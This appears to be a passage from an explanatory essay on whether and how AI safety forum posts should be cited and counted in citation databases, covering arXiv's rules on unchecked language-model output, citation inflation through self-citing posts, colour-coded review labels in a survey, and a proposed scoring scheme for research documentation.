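Software can now do much of the conversion, but authors need to check the output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv may suspend authors for a year if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist. A volunteer who converted other people's posts in bulk might not be able to submit them, because arXiv expects authors to submit their own work and accepts third-party submissions only under limited conditions.

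An arXiv version is probably still worth the effort for most substantial experimental studies, but a DOI and good page metadata are likely a better choice for a monthly note or an essay.

### The case for leaving posts out of citation measures

All of this assumes that posts should have citation counts. There is a good argument that they shouldn't, at least when the counts help decide who gets a job or a grant.

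A citation count is useful to a hiring committee only if citations are hard to manufacture. Peer review helps by making each new citing document slow and laborious to produce, though it doesn't guarantee this. A forum post can take ten minutes. If someone writes ten posts and links each one to all the earlier ones, that makes 45 citations. The first post has nine, the second has eight, and so on down to none, which gives the author an h-index of 5 before anyone else has read the posts. With 20 posts, the h-index would be 10.

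Even if a database excluded self-citations, a few friends could cite one another, or one person could use several accounts. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences that accepts essays and critiques, already threatens in its *Moderation Policy* to ban people whose submissions seem intended to manipulate citation counts. A database that counted posts automatically would have to police them too, or rely on forum moderators who never agreed to guard against citation manipulation.

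Quality also matters, because forum votes don't replace peer review. A researcher who spent a year getting a paper through review could fairly object if an evaluator gave the same weight to a speculative post written over a weekend.

### The case for including whatever people used

A work's influence is separate from its quality. A history of sparse autoencoders has to include Conjecture's 2022 report, whether or not a referee ever approved it, because Cunningham and colleagues built on it.

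This holds even for documents with mistakes, because leaving them out would make the history less reliable. Nanda's guide, for example, credited activation patching to the wrong paper, and a historian who wants to know why others repeated the error needs the guide in the record.

Peer review also doesn't explain which work databases currently include. They count citations to and from arXiv preprints, which no journal has reviewed. arXiv differs from a forum in having moderators and endorsements, but a database that includes preprints doesn't require formal review. If *Toy Models* can have a citation count because its authors uploaded a static copy to arXiv, it is hard to justify denying one to *A Mathematical Framework*.

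Formal records can be padded too, as the false references in Crossref's journal metadata show. Borrego and Urbano note that other databases copied these references. If a forum post were padded, anyone who opened it could at least see the padding.

Separating citations *of* posts from citations *by* posts resolves much of the disagreement. Counting a peer-reviewed paper's citation of a forum post doesn't reward anyone for writing more posts, because only another paper can add to the total. Citation counts become easy to inflate only when links from posts count too. An evaluator could therefore count citations from papers and ignore those from posts. A historian needs both, because a post with no recorded citations looks like the origin of an idea, but a historian also reads the documents and can discard a group of posts that cite one another.

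An evaluator following this compromise would still underrate a post if most of the people who used it also wrote only posts. That may be acceptable for a decision about someone's career, because the resulting number is harder to fake.

### Marking what has been reviewed

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues includes unreviewed work and labels it by citation colour. Orange citations refer to books and peer-reviewed journal and conference papers. Green citations refer to everything without formal peer review, including preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. Barez and colleagues warn readers not to assume that green means lower quality, since some of this work comes from leading organisations and may have had substantial internal review. They still ask readers to treat unreviewed work with "appropriate caution".

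The system takes little effort to use, is easy to understand, and lets a survey acknowledge an influential post without vouching for it. But green covers both a long Anthropic article that several colleagues checked and a half-page conjecture. The colours also go out of date. Cunningham and colleagues' paper would have been green in 2023 and orange after ICLR accepted it, so the survey advises readers to check a work's current status.

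A citation database could store the review status with each record and let users filter by it. A committee could then count only reviewed work, and a historian could count everything, using the same data.

### Judging the claim instead of the venue

Peer-review status is only a rough guide to how well a work supports its claims. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes judging safety research by its documentation, wherever it appears. An assessor scores each work as absent (0), partial (1) or met (2) on eight principles, which cover matters such as openness, independent verification and the treatment of uncertainty.

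The fifth principle is that research outputs should be citable and durable. Full marks require a versioned release, a permanent identifier such as a DOI, a licence, a description of the software environment and a statement of who will maintain the material. Following it would also fix several of the indexing problems described above, though that isn't Navaie's main purpose.

The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone posting an early idea has to label conjectures clearly, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If people will use a claim to justify releasing an AI system, all eight principles apply. This suits the forums better than dividing work into reviewed and unreviewed, because a tentative post can meet the standard set for it.

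Navaie tried the scoring on eight influential works. The only one on mechanistic interpretability, by Elhage and colleagues (2021), scored 1 for citable outputs. Four papers on training models with human preferences averaged 0.5, and the other three works scored 0. The interpretability work did comparatively well on this principle even though it wasn't published in a journal or at a conference. But eight hand-picked works, mostly scored by one person, are weak evidence. A second person scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the individual scores.

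In a separate pilot of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Navaie treats this as the strongest sign that the field lacks independent verification. The measure is harsh, because other teams usually replicate a paper after it comes out, too late for the paper to cite them. Still, a paper can pass review without anyone having tried to reproduce it.

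To discourage superficial compliance, the proposal includes random checks of released materials and a lottery that selects important claims for independent testing. Authors would also publish digital fingerprints of their files so anyone could detect an unannounced change. For posts, these fingerprints would expose the undated edits that make them hard to cite. None of these measures would stop a group of authors from citing one another.

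All this takes time, and a laboratory that adopted the rules alone would take on extra work that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences, funders or regulators impose the rules, and describes the code as a proposal whose benefits nobody has yet tested.
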